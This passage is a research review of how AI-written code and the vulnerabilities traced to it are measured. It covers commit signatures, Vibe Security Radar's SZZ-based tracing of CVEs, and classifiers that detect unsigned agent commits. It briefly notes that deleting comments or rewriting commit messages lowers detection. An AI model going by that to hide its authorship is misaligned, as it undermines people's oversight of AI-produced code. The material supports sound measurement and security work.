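They then ran CodeQL, a static analysis tool that searches code for known error patterns without running it. It found at least one weakness with a CWE number in 861 of the 7,117 files, or 12.1%. However, not every weakness with a CWE number is a security hole. In the Python files that credited Copilot, 136 of the 238 findings (57%) were variables that the code set but never used.

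### Commits that credit an AI tool

*LLMVul* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) searched commits instead of comments. It scanned 321,080 commits from 1,200 popular C and C++ projects for names and phrases that AI tools and their users leave behind, using up to 47 text patterns. The patterns matched 7,018 commits, or 2.2%.

The paper graded a co-author line inserted by a tool as a strong signal of AI use, and a developer's own phrase, such as "generated with ChatGPT", as a medium one. Strong signals supported 89.2% of the functions (self-contained pieces of code) it then extracted. The grading is sensible, but VS Code was adding co-author lines by mistake during weeks that the dataset covers, and those lines would look like strong signals.

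The 2.2% is easy to misread as the current share of AI-written commits. It pools commits from November 2022 to September 2026, and for more than half of that period Claude Code, which supplied about two-thirds of the extracted functions, did not exist. In the data of Horikawa and colleagues, Claude Code's share of the commits they tested rose from 0.3% in mid-2025 to 10.8% in August 2026. Some of that rise could reflect more signing as well as more use. (Farhad and Dass do not help matters by citing the same earlier study for a share of about 2% and, together with another, for a share of 20–30%.)

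Farhad and Dass extracted 21,430 distinct functions from the added and changed lines of marked commits and treated them all as AI-generated. One project, Serial-Studio, supplied 6,159 of them, so its code strongly affects any overall rate. They checked each function with two static-analysis tools and a set of 54 text patterns. They classified a function as vulnerable if at least two of the three methods flagged it, and as safe if none did.

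| Result | Functions |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 1,540 (7.2%) |
| Safe | 17,211 (80.3%) |
| Uncertain, with one method flagging it | 2,679 (12.5%) |

### Why these rates say little about missing authorization

The methods that Farhad and Dass used would probably have missed the flaw in the invoice handler. They mainly detect dangerous code that is present, such as a call that copies data without checking its length, but the handler's flaw is a missing line. A C++ version of the handler would probably have received no flags and entered the dataset as a safe function.

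The results fit this expectation. Copying data into too small a space and writing outside the allotted memory account for 972 of the 1,540 vulnerable functions, or 63%. The remaining categories include path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder) and integer overflow, but not missing or incorrect authorization. Many C and C++ projects also have no user accounts, so they have no ownership rules to break.

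A safe function can also look unprotected when examined on its own, because a web application may check permissions before calling it or rely on row-level security in the database. Even a careful human reader would need to see the rest of the program to know whether the function is safe.

Farhad and Dass had two people review 100 functions by hand, all drawn from those already labeled vulnerable. The two agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Because they reviewed none of the 17,211 functions labeled safe, they could find false alarms but not missed authorization flaws.

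CodeQL can do more than search for dangerous calls, but Schreiber and Tippe say it cannot identify logical flaws, and a missing ownership check is a logical flaw. The nearest item among their most frequent findings is a failure to limit repeated login attempts, with 81 instances in JavaScript files containing a credit to ChatGPT, but this is an authentication weakness rather than an authorization one.

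The 12.1% and 7.2% figures also can't be compared with the 64% for broken access control reported by Deng and colleagues, who examined whole web applications and whose method could detect a missing check. Neither Schreiber and Tippe nor Farhad and Dass ran the same analysis on unmarked code, so their percentages don't show that AI-written code is worse than human-written code, even for the flaws their tools can find.

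### How far to trust a signature, or its absence

An agent's own account in the author field is the best evidence among these marks, because the service normally fills it in and a developer has little reason to fake it. A co-author line from Claude Code or Cursor is also good evidence that the tool took part. Copilot lines from VS Code need more care, and I would treat those from late April and early May 2026 as unverified. The reliability of a comment depends on the developer who wrote it. A configuration folder doesn't show whether the tool was used for any particular commit.

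A signature applies to a whole commit, so even a truthful one doesn't show who wrote each line. If an agent writes an invoice handler with an ownership check and the developer deletes the check before committing, the flawed handler is still recorded under the agent's name. A commit can also carry several agents' signatures, and Horikawa and colleagues excluded 243 such commits from their data. Separating the contributions would require a line-by-line record made while the code was being written.

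A missing signature is much weaker evidence. Horikawa and colleagues advise researchers to read a "human" label as meaning only that no recognized evidence of an agent was found, and their attempts to detect unsigned agent commits by other means did not produce reliable labels. They suggest that maintainers who need to know whether an agent was used should require disclosure and enforce it with an automated check. This would make a missing signature more informative, although the check could confirm only that a developer had made a declaration, not that it was true.

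A commit's age is a better guide to whether a person wrote it. GitHub released the first technical preview of Copilot on June 29, 2021, and researchers can be fairly confident that people wrote nearly all the code committed before then. But old commits make a poor comparison group. Horikawa and colleagues found that newer commits labeled human have longer messages and change more lines per file than older ones, so a difference between old human commits and new agent commits may partly reflect the passage of time.

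Counts of signed commits can still give a minimum for the number of commits that involved agents, if false signatures are rare or researchers have removed them. The same condition applies to projects such as Vibe Security Radar, which look for a signature on the commit that introduced a published vulnerability. A genuine signature there is good evidence that an AI tool was used in the change, but a missing signature doesn't rule this out.

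## Tracing published vulnerabilities back to AI-signed commits

*Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of vulnerabilities that researchers have traced to commits with an AI signature. Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) started it in May 2025. The project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, complained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that everyone was calling AI code insecure but nobody was tracking the flaws that reached real users.

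The researchers start from a published advisory and work backwards through the code's history. A case can be listed only if the fix is public, the trace from the fix leads to the commit that introduced the vulnerability, and that commit still has its AI signature. Most advisories are excluded because they have no known fix. Cases involving missing authorization checks are also unusually easy to lose during the trace.

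### From an advisory to a verdict

Suppose the invoice application is open source and its maintainers have published an advisory for the flaw Alice found. The Vibe Security Radar researchers would collect the advisory in a bulk download from OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, or from GitHub's advisory database. They would then look in the public records, including those in the US National Vulnerability Database, for a link to the fix commit. If they found none, they would search GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number.

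They use `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file, to trace the fix back to commits that might have introduced the flaw. They run it only on files that a language model has judged relevant to security, so a documentation change in the same fix doesn't add suspect commits. They check each suspect commit for the signatures of 40 AI tools, including Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Lovable, and ignore routine bots such as Dependabot, which updates software packages.

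A signed commit may be unrelated to the flaw. For example, an agent may have reformatted the invoice handler a year after a person wrote it. The researchers therefore have a language model read the fix and describe the vulnerability, its root cause and the faulty code. The model then compares each signed commit with that description and judges whether the commit introduced the flaw. If it rates every signed commit as unrelated or an unlikely cause, the researchers leave the advisory off the list.

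The signature needs to be on the commit that introduced the vulnerability, because AI agents also fix vulnerabilities, and an agent's name on a fix is no evidence about who wrote the flaw. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for traces of agents in the fixes that GitHub advisories cite.

It is unclear how often the model's verdicts are right. The project's method page names Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the judge and warns that this lightweight model may misclassify borderline cases. The public list names GPT-5.4 High beside each recent entry, and Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine about agents that can search the whole repository. These accounts may describe successive versions or stages of the method. Starlog's *Vibe Security Radar*, an unsigned summary of the project's documentation, describes a screening model followed by an agent that investigates the remaining candidates. It says about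 80% of the cases that pass the screening are genuine.

If the same share applied to the final list of 78, about 16 entries would be wrong, although the agent should remove some of the screening model's mistakes. The project gives no error rate for its final verdicts. People who had not seen the verdicts could measure one fairly simply by examining a sample of the listed commits and some signed commits that the model had cleared.

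### The counts and their denominators

| Date | Cases | Advisories scanned | Cases as a share of advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20, 2026 | 74 | 43,849 | 0.17% |
| March 24, 2026 | 78 | 46,831 | 0.17% |

The March 20 figures come from The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* and the March 24 figures from the project's own list. Researchers and journalists often call the cases CVEs, but some have only a GitHub advisory number. Forty-three of the 78 were of high or critical severity.

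The researchers had a known fix for only about 11,240 of the 46,831 advisories (24%). They could not have traced the other 35,600 or so, whoever wrote the code. Dividing 78 by 11,240 gives about 0.7%, four times the share in the table. This is still not the prevalence of AI-written flaws among traceable advisories, because tracing can fail and signatures can disappear.

Zhao told The Register that the count could be viewed as a lower bound, not as a ratio. He said the remaining cases were not necessarily written by humans: "It means we could not detect AI involvement in those cases." This distinction is easy to lose when others cite the count. *VibeGuard* (2026) lists the 74 cases among studies that have "quantified the security cost" of AI-generated code, next to a finding that Copilot produced vulnerable code in about 40% of security-sensitive scenarios. The Copilot figure is a rate from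 a test with a known number of scenarios, while the count of 74 has no comparable denominator.

VS Code began crediting Copilot by default a month after coverage ended, so that change can't have added false cases. Some of the model's verdicts may be mistaken, but it would take a great many mistakes to outweigh the AI-written flaws that the method misses.

Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 cases in 2025 and 56 in early 2026. Infosecurity Magazine breaks the 56 down into six in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. March alone had already exceeded the 2025 total before the month ended. The rise could reflect more AI-written code, more of it being signed, or more scrutiny of a few AI-built projects. Five of the ten most recent entries on March 24 concerned a single project, OpenClaw, an AI agent that people control through chat services.

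These figures are now old. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, which appeared after mid-July 2026, still gives 78 cases, with coverage to March 24. According to the research organization Epoch AI (2026), notable organizations published around 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. If the Radar's count has risen since March, part of the rise may come from people searching both old and new code more thoroughly for flaws.

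### What SZZ does with a missing check

The tracing step uses SZZ, a method named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. SZZ takes the lines that a fix deleted or changed and attributes the bug to the commits that last modified them. This assumes that the repaired lines caused the bug.

Consider an invented history of the invoice handler. In January, Claude Code writes the handler without an ownership check and signs the commit. In March, a developer renames a variable in the line that looks up the invoice, without using AI. In June, the maintainers learn of the flaw and fix it. Whether SZZ finds Claude Code's commit depends on how they write the fix:

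| The June fix | Commit that SZZ blames | AI signature found? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the ownership check as a new line | None, because no old line changed | No |
| Adds the check and also tidies the `return` line | January, when Claude Code wrote the `return` line | Yes |
| Puts the owner's number into the database query | March, when the developer renamed the variable | No |

All three fixes repair the same flaw equally well, but only one leads to the right commit, and it does so because the maintainers happened to tidy an unrelated line.

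Researchers have known about the problem with added lines for years. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, calls SZZ "intrinsically unable" to give a result for a fix that removes no lines. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) give an example very similar to the invoice handler, in which a commit adds a function that fails to validate its inputs and the fix adds the validation.

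SZZ also fails when the fix and the flaw are in different files. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) found 1,174 links between a fix and its origin that SZZ could not recover, mainly because the two were in different files. Authorization code could easily produce such cases. For example, an agent might remove a permission check from a file that all handlers share, and the maintainers might fix the flaw by adding a check to each handler.

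SZZ can blame the wrong commit, which can be more harmful than giving no answer. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) examined 311 fixes on which every tested version of SZZ had failed. In some, the added lines had repaired the bug and the deleted lines were unrelated to it. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes a security fix in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, that added a condition to an existing `if` statement. SZZ treated the old statement as the cause and blamed the wrong commit. It would make the same mistake with a fix that added an ownership condition to an existing login check.

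One remedy is to trace the old lines around an added line. *PR-SZZ* (2022) describes a version of SZZ that traces every line in the block of code containing the addition. For the invoice handler, this would find both the January and March commits. The right commit would at least be among the candidates, and a language model could probably rule out the one that renamed the variable.

The Radar's researchers describe their tracing only as "SZZ-style" and do not explain how they treat fixes that only add lines. Their language model judges only the signed commits that the trace has already found, so it can remove false cases from the list but can't restore missed ones. The list therefore probably underrepresents missing authorization checks, even where the AI signatures have survived.

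### Letting an agent search the history

Newer methods have an AI agent look for the introducing commit. Risse and Böhme's SZZ-Agent first considers the commits that plain SZZ identifies. If SZZ finds none, or none looks responsible, the agent reads the affected files as they stood halfway through their history, decides whether the bug was already there, and repeats this on the half that must contain the introducing commit. Once no more than 33 commits remain, it reads them all and chooses one.

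In principle, this works for an omission, because the agent doesn't need an old line to trace. It would find that the invoice handler had no ownership check in May, February or late January, and that the handler did not exist before then.

Risse and Böhme compared the methods on 200 bug fixes in the Linux kernel for which developers had recorded the introducing commit:

| Method | Blamed commits that were right | Introducing commits found |
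|---|---|---|
| Plain SZZ | 49% | 60% |
| V-SZZ, designed for vulnerabilities | 44% | 55% |
| LLM4SZZ, which adds a language model | 65% | 64% |
| SZZ-Agent | 78% | 76% |

The percentages are averages over the fixes. About half of the commits that plain SZZ flagged were wrong, so a project that uses it needs a way to check the results. V-SZZ did slightly worse, even though it was designed for security flaws. It follows lines back to the earliest commit that changed them, on the theory that vulnerabilities tend to be old.

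*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent even more freedom. Claude Code received a repository and a fix, with any hints about the answer removed from the fix's message, and could use any search method. On 79 Java bugs, 77% of the commits it identified were correct and it found 78% of the bug-introducing commits, compared with 28% and 66% for plain SZZ. Claude Code rarely used `git blame`. In about 80% of the runs, it began by reading the list of commits and then opened the ones that looked relevant.

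The researchers then examined the 22 bugs on which Claude Code had disagreed with the reference answers at least once. Claude Code was wrong on six, the reference answer was wrong on seven, and the right answer was ambiguous or incomplete on nine. After the researchers corrected four answers and dropped 12 bugs, both of Claude Code's figures rose to about 94%. These figures are probably somewhat generous, because the researchers did not re-examine the bugs on which Claude Code had agreed with the reference. If both had given the same wrong answer, it would have counted as a success.

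These tests covered bugs in general, and the results may not hold for authorization flaws, because the code may not show, for example, that invoices are private. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) still calls automatic attribution unreliable, though it says agents improve it. The study used an agent to propose which commits introduced the vulnerabilities, but accepted its proposals only after separate validation.

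### When a check becomes necessary later

Four of the bugs that Kondo and colleagues dropped had two plausible origins. An earlier commit had introduced faulty code that did no harm until a later commit changed how the program used it. The researchers confirmed this with a test that passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix. Claude Code usually chose the earlier commit while the reference answer was the later one, though the reverse also happened.

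Authorization flaws are prone to this because whether a check is missing depends on who can reach the code. In the earlier example, a person wrote an invoice handler for private use, and a coding agent later added user accounts. Suppose the agent signed its commit.

Tracing the handler's lines would lead to the person, and the Radar would find no signature. The agent would be identified only by a method that looks for the first version in which one customer can read another's invoices. *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) calls that version's commit the "first-failing commit". It also cites Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues, who object that a bug's appearance after a change is not enough to show that the change introduced it. Here the agent's commit arguably did introduce the bug, since whoever opens a private program to customers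 ought to review what those customers can reach. Someone could equally argue that the handler was unsafe from the start.

The roles could also be reversed, with an agent writing and signing a handler for a private prototype and a person later opening the prototype to customers. Tracing the handler's lines would then lead to the agent, and the Radar's model might classify the case as AI-caused. Ambiguous histories can therefore add cases to the list as well as remove them.

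Sometimes no commit introduced the vulnerability. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021) describes bugs that come from outside the code's recorded history, such as a change in requirements or in another company's software. For example, the owner of a staff-only invoicing tool might give customers access by changing a setting at the company's login provider. The repository would not change, so there would be no introducing commit to check for an AI tool's signature.

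### Authorization flaws on the list

Despite these difficulties, the Radar has caught authorization flaws. Three of the ten most recent entries as of March 24 are clear examples, and the list names Claude Code as the tool in each.

CVE-2026-33890, a vulnerability in an application called MyTube, let a visitor who had not logged in gain administrator rights by registering a passkey, a login credential that replaces a password. Registering a credential is part of authentication, but deciding who may register one for an administrator is authorization. The description suggests that the program had no such check. If so, a vulnerability caused by a missing check can still be included in the list, presumably when its fix also changes some existing lines.

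The other two flaws are in OpenClaw, an agent whose owners can list the people allowed to give it instructions. In CVE-2026-32021, OpenClaw's connection to the chat service Feishu checked the sender's display name against this list, as well as the sender's fixed ID. Users choose their own display names, so an attacker could set theirs to an approved person's ID and pass the check. This is the same kind of mistake as trusting a user number that the browser sends.

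CVE-2026-31998 affected the connection to another chat service, Synology Chat. If the owner turned on the list of allowed people but left it empty, OpenClaw let every Synology sender through. An invented piece of Python shows how this can happen:

```python
if allowed_ids and sender.id not in allowed_ids:
    return forbidden()
```

Python treats an empty list as false, so when `allowed_ids` is empty, the program skips the second condition and refuses no one. Deleting `allowed_ids and` fixes this. Because the fix changes an existing line, SZZ can trace that line to the commit that added it.

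Both OpenClaw flaws are incorrect checks rather than missing ones, which probably made them easier to trace. The Synology flaw affected only versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23, so the faulty code most likely arrived in 2026.2.22. An investigator could further test the Radar's attribution by checking whether the commit it lists as the source first appeared in that release. The same test isn't possible for the Feishu flaw, because its published range covers all versions before 2026.2.22 and doesn't give a first affected release.

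Georgia Tech cites command injection, authentication bypass and server-side request forgery (tricking a server into contacting addresses the attacker chooses) as examples of the project's findings, but gives no totals by type. Someone would have to classify the 78 entries to count the authorization flaws among them.

### Why Claude Code leads the list

The Register attributes 27 of the 35 cases in March (77%) to Claude Code, four to GitHub Copilot, two to Devin, and one each to Cursor and a tool called Aether.

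Zhao's explanation is that Claude Code "always leaves a signature" while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. "By default" would be more accurate than "always", since users can remove the line, but the difference in signatures still skews the count. Suppose two tools each introduce 100 traceable flaws. If 90% of the first tool's commits keep their signatures and 10% of the second tool's do, the list will include 90 flaws from the first tool and ten from the second.

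Claude Code's share of the cases also depends on how heavily it is used. It made 83% of the agent commits that Horikawa and colleagues identified, so its 77% of the March cases is about what one would expect if its signed commits were no more likely to contain flaws than those of other tools. The comparison is rough because the two projects cover different repositories and tools. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) used a snapshot in which Copilot's coding agent had made more commits (1,127,201) than Claude Code (850,157), while Zhao put Claude Code's total above 15 million in March 2026. Claude Code's lead on the Radar could therefore look large or unremarkable, depending on the dataset and the date. A fair ranking of the tools would require the number of flaws per signed commit in similar projects.

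### Are there five to ten times as many?

Zhao estimates that the true number of AI-caused vulnerabilities is five to ten times what the Radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 across open-source software. He bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, which had more than 300 security advisories and, he says, relied heavily on vibe coding. Its developers had stripped out most of the AI traces, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases there.

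If AI tools caused all 300 flaws, the true number for OpenClaw would be 15 times the confirmed number. An estimate of five to ten times would mean they caused 100 to 200. That is plausible for a heavily vibe-coded project, but nobody has established what share of the flaws AI tools caused. Stripping also doesn't explain every unconfirmed case, because the Radar would miss a flaw that had no fix to trace or whose fix only added lines.

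Extending the multiplier to other projects is harder to justify. OpenClaw accounts for about 20 of the 74 cases, leaving 54 elsewhere. The total depends on how many AI-caused flaws there are for each of those 54:

| AI-caused flaws in OpenClaw | AI-caused flaws elsewhere for each one found | Total | Multiple of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 204 | 2.8 |
| 300 | 1 | 354 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 5 | 420 | 5.7 |
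| 300 | 8 | 732 | 9.9 |

If AI tools caused every flaw in OpenClaw, that project alone could almost account for a fivefold total. A tenfold total would require undetected AI work on a similar scale in other projects. Zhao chose OpenClaw because its traces were missing, so it may well be an extreme case. But the table omits projects in which the Radar found nothing because every developer used inline completions or pasted code from a chat window. Five to ten times is a reasonable guess, though the evidence is also consistent with three or twenty times.

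Zhao also told The Register that Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits. If AI had caused only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities, he argued, AI-written code would have to be "orders of magnitude" safer than human-written code. He did not find that credible and concluded that the count was low because detection missed cases.

The gap is smaller than it looks. A 4% share of 50,000 vulnerabilities would be about 2,000, or 27 times the 74 that the Radar found. But the researchers had a fix for only about 11,240 of the advisories in the March 24 count, and 4% of those is about 450, just under six times the 78 cases. Even this smaller gap may not be due to hidden AI work, because many of the vulnerabilities are older than Claude Code. Public commits also include a lot of code in small personal repositories, where nobody is likely to look for vulnerabilities or publish an advisory.

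The argument also assumes that AI-written and human-written code have similar flaw rates, so a count corrected on that assumption can't be used to test it. Some evidence suggests the rates might differ. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports that AI commits preceded later human bug fixes less often than chance would predict, and attributes this to developers giving agents a disproportionate amount of bug fixing and maintenance. The result covers bugs of all kinds, and it comes from an SZZ analysis, which would miss fixes that only add a check.

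A better multiplier would require a way to recognize AI-written code that has lost its signature. Zhao's team is working on models that would do this using the code's variable names, function structure and error handling.

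## Recognizing AI-written code by its style

Models like those Zhao's team is building are style classifiers. They learn from examples grouped by known author, then score new code by how closely it resembles each group. They don't require a signature, so in principle they could identify agent commits even after developers have removed the marks. But much of the recognizable style is in the text around the code, and scores are least reliable for short pieces of code such as the invoice handler.

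### What a classifier measures

The smallest clue is the choice of each token (a word, symbol or fragment of code). A language model can calculate how probable each token is, given the tokens before it. Language models tend to generate probable tokens, so many detectors are based on the assumption that AI-written code is more predictable than human code.

In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six measures based on predictability. They scored each by ROC AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI-written item above a random human-written one. All six averaged between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. One likely reason is that much of a program is predictable whoever writes it. For example, almost any programmer would end the invoice handler with `return invoice`.

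Xu and colleagues did better by training two versions of one language model, one on AI-written files and the other on human-written files. They then scored each token by the difference between the two:

```
score = log(probability in the AI-trained version)
      − log(probability in the human-trained version)
```

If both versions give `return` a probability of 0.9, that token scores 0. If the AI-trained version gives the name `invoice_record` a probability of 0.2 and the human-trained version gives it 0.1, the token scores about 0.69. Averaging these scores over each file produced an AUC of 0.838.

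Layout helps less; a classifier that used only whitespace scored about 0.60. The two-version method relies heavily on comments. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of human-written files, it caught 47% of files containing AI-written code, but only 21% after the researchers removed the comments. Someone who wants to hide their use of AI can therefore reduce the chance of detection by deleting comments.

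Other clues come from commits and pull requests, which show how many lines and files changed, what kinds of files they were, and how the author described the change.

### Telling one agent from another

The highest published scores are for the narrower task of identifying which agent made a pull request that is already known to come from an agent. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (January 2026), Ghaleb classified AIDev's pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code using 41 features, including message length, the spread of changes across files, and comment density. The classifier achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.2%.

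That average weights each agent by its number of pull requests, so Codex dominates it. The unweighted average of the five agents' scores is about 89%. The classifier identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and misclassified many of the rest as Devin's.

Signatures probably helped the January classifier as well. Its most important feature was the share of commit messages with several lines, and adding a co-author line turns a one-line message into a multi-line one. In *AgenTag*, published in August, Ghaleb removed signatures, tool links and templates before measuring anything, and the share of Copilot's messages with several lines fell from 55% to 2%. In January he had described Codex's commit messages as unusually detailed, but the August results showed that they were unusually short. A feature can be important to a classifier because an agent scores low on it, so importance alone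 doesn't show that an agent's messages are detailed.

AgenTag converts each pull request into a list of numbers and trains a model to place pull requests by the same agent close together. It then attributes a new pull request to the agent whose average position is nearest. Even without signatures, it identified the five agents with a weighted F1 of 0.96. Claude Code was again the exception, with an F1 of 0.45 from the text alone, compared with 0.72 when the signatures were left in.

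Identifying which agent wrote a pull request is easier than telling whether an agent or a person wrote it, partly because the candidates are five products, each with defaults that recur across thousands of repositories. Copilot, for example, began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". People have no common template: some write one-word commit messages, some write long, careful ones, and some follow the same conventions as the agents. A classifier trained only on agents also has no "none of these" option, so it would assign a human pull request to the agent whose work it most resembled.

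In AgenTag, Ghaleb added human pull requests, and the model's F1 score was 0.89 on equal numbers of agent and human examples. The model scored 0.85 with only titles and descriptions, and 0.65 with only the code changes. With titles and descriptions, it scored 0.81 on repositories that were not in its training data and contained both kinds of pull request.

Testing on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests makes the task look easier than it would be in most repositories. On such a test, a detector that caught 89% of agent pull requests and wrongly flagged 11% of human ones would score an F1 of 0.89. If agents made 5.9% of the pull requests, only about 34% of that detector's flags would be right.

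### Agent commits without their signatures

Horikawa and colleagues measured precision at a realistic share of agent commits. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 public repositories in three 15-month periods: before Copilot, after Copilot and ChatGPT but before coding agents, and from June 2025 to August 2026. Every repository had at least 100 stars and 400 commits in each period, so the sample favors mature, busy projects.

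To simulate missing signatures, they deleted attribution lines, tool links and templates, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They then trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others, using 2.7 million commits from the third period. Signatures identified 5.9% of these as agent commits.

| Detector and evidence | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, on 32 measurements of the message and change | 0.792 | 18.4% | 47.3% |
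| TF-IDF, on the message and the code change | 0.859 | 33.2% | 49.7% |
| TF-IDF, on the message alone | 0.859 | 32.0% | 53.4% |
| TF-IDF, on the code change alone | 0.716 | 14.6% | 38.8% |

XGBoost combines many small decision trees. TF-IDF gives most weight to words that are frequent in one commit and rare in the others. Adding the code change to the commit message did not raise TF-IDF's AUC. On a smaller sample, a general language model, gpt-6-sol, did about as well as the trained detectors, with an AUC of 0.80 after seeing 16 examples.

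The best detector had an AUC of 0.859, but two-thirds of the commits it flagged were labeled human. It caught half of the agent commits, and its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged only about 6% of the human ones. Because human commits outnumbered agent commits by 16 to one, there were still about twice as many false positives as correctly flagged agent commits. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.35%.

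Looking only at the most suspicious commits did not help much. Among the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 31.6% were agent commits, and these made up only 5.3% of all agent commits in the test.

Most of the signal came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, while the median human message had 10. A detector that used only three numbers (words in the message, lines changed and files changed) reached an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as XGBoost with all 32 measurements. When the researchers compared Claude Code commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543.

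Suppose Claude Code adds a one-line ownership check to an invoice handler and writes a three-paragraph commit message. A detector might well flag the commit as AI-written. If the developer replaces the message with "fix invoices", the only evidence left is the changed line, which a person could easily have written.

### What the human labels may hide

Some of the detectors' apparent false alarms may be correct detections, because Horikawa and colleagues' data counts unsigned agent work as human. Of every 100 commits that the best detector flagged, 33 were labeled as agent work and 67 as human work. If 15 of those 67 were really unsigned agent work, the detector's precision would be 48% rather than 33%.

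AgenTag provides some evidence that this happens. Ghaleb used a model that could not see AI signatures to score pull requests labeled as human, then checked the original text for signatures. Explicit AI signatures appeared in 5% of these pull requests, but in 39% of those the model scored as more than 90% likely to be an agent's. Undisclosed agent work is probably also concentrated among the high-scoring pull requests, but this method cannot count it.

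Even so, Horikawa and colleagues say the direction of the overall bias is unknown. Mislabeled commits also enter the training data, where they train the detector to classify some agent habits as human. Signed commits can also contain people's work. The test may be too easy as well, because the researchers masked signatures that developers had left in place, and a developer who deliberately removes a signature may also rewrite the commit message.

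### New agents and later months

A deployed detector will encounter agents that did not exist when its developers trained it. Horikawa and colleagues simulated this by leaving one agent out of the training data, along with every repository containing it. When they left out Claude Code, XGBoost's AUC for that agent fell to 0.702, and TF-IDF's fell to 0.524, barely better than chance. With a threshold chosen on the other agents, XGBoost caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

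Results for some smaller agents looked better. XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.921 for Google's Jules, which was not in its training data. But Jules made only 0.2% of the commits in that test, so 98% of the flags were wrong. AgenTag, which can label a pull request "unknown agent", separated unfamiliar agents from familiar ones with an average AUC of 0.84. Ghaleb recommends using such flags to choose pull requests for review rather than to settle who wrote them.

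Performance also changed from month to month. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and did not retrain it. Its AUC for Copilot was 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. One possible explanation is a change in Copilot's templates. In February 2026, 26.3% of Copilot's messages included the line "Initial plan". By April the figure was down to 8.8%, and it later recovered.

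The same frozen detector's precision for Claude Code rose from 2.8% to 32.0% over the test months because Claude Code became far more common among the commits, not because the detector got better at recognizing it. The number of flagged commits could therefore change over time because of new templates, a different mix of tools or real growth in AI use, and the flags alone would not be enough to tell which.

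### Detectors that use only the code

Researchers often get CVE-linked code as files or fragments without an informative commit message, so they need a detector that works on code alone. Whole files give a detector more evidence than small commits do. Xu and colleagues tested theirs on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022 and found false positive rates of 0.55% to 0.81%, depending on the version. The rate was much higher in some programming languages, and the test doesn't show how the detector would treat code that people write now.

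Accuracy fell as the code samples got shorter. When the same researchers tried to identify individual AI-written lines, the false positive rate on the old human code was 17.3%. On an outside collection of files with mixed authorship, where AI-written passages were typically two lines long (the invoice handler has four), the AUC for single lines was 0.589.

Code detectors also have trouble with code from unfamiliar sources. On DroidCollection, a benchmark built by other researchers, one version of Xu and colleagues' detector caught 14.5% of AI-involved files at a 1% false positive rate. After further training on DroidCollection's examples, it caught 94%. Xu and colleagues concluded that most of the difference between AI and human examples in such a collection comes from how its makers generated the code.

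SemEval-2026 Task 13, a 2026 competition, tested how well detectors of AI-written code handle unfamiliar languages and types of code. The organizers supplied 500,000 training samples, about 457,000 of them in Python, according to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026). The samples were short algorithmic exercises, and the test added other languages as well as research and production code. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.789 on the unfamiliar material, compared with 0.305 for the organizers' baseline. Detectors can evidently work well on unfamiliar code, but a high score on familiar code doesn't guarantee that they will.

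Researchers who apply detectors to real repositories usually can't check the results. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) notes that the best threshold varies with the dataset and that real repositories lack the labeled examples needed to choose one.

### A detector applied to published vulnerabilities

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a code detector to estimate how many published vulnerabilities are in AI-written code. They applied it to commits made between 2022 and mid-2025 in GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. Unlike Vibe Security Radar, which relies on signatures, their method could in principle include unsigned AI work.

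The detector combines five models that other developers built to recognize AI-written prose. If the most conservative model classifies a sample as AI-written with at least 90% confidence, the detector accepts that label. Otherwise, it labels the sample AI-written if the weighted average of all five scores is at least 0.53.

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on a balanced benchmark of about 80,000 files. The human half came from GitHub commits made between 2008 and 2010, long before AI coding tools. They generated the other half by asking 11 language models to complete 165 programming tasks. On the 70% of the benchmark reserved for the final test, the detector achieved 71.8% accuracy, 71.6% precision and 72.2% recall.

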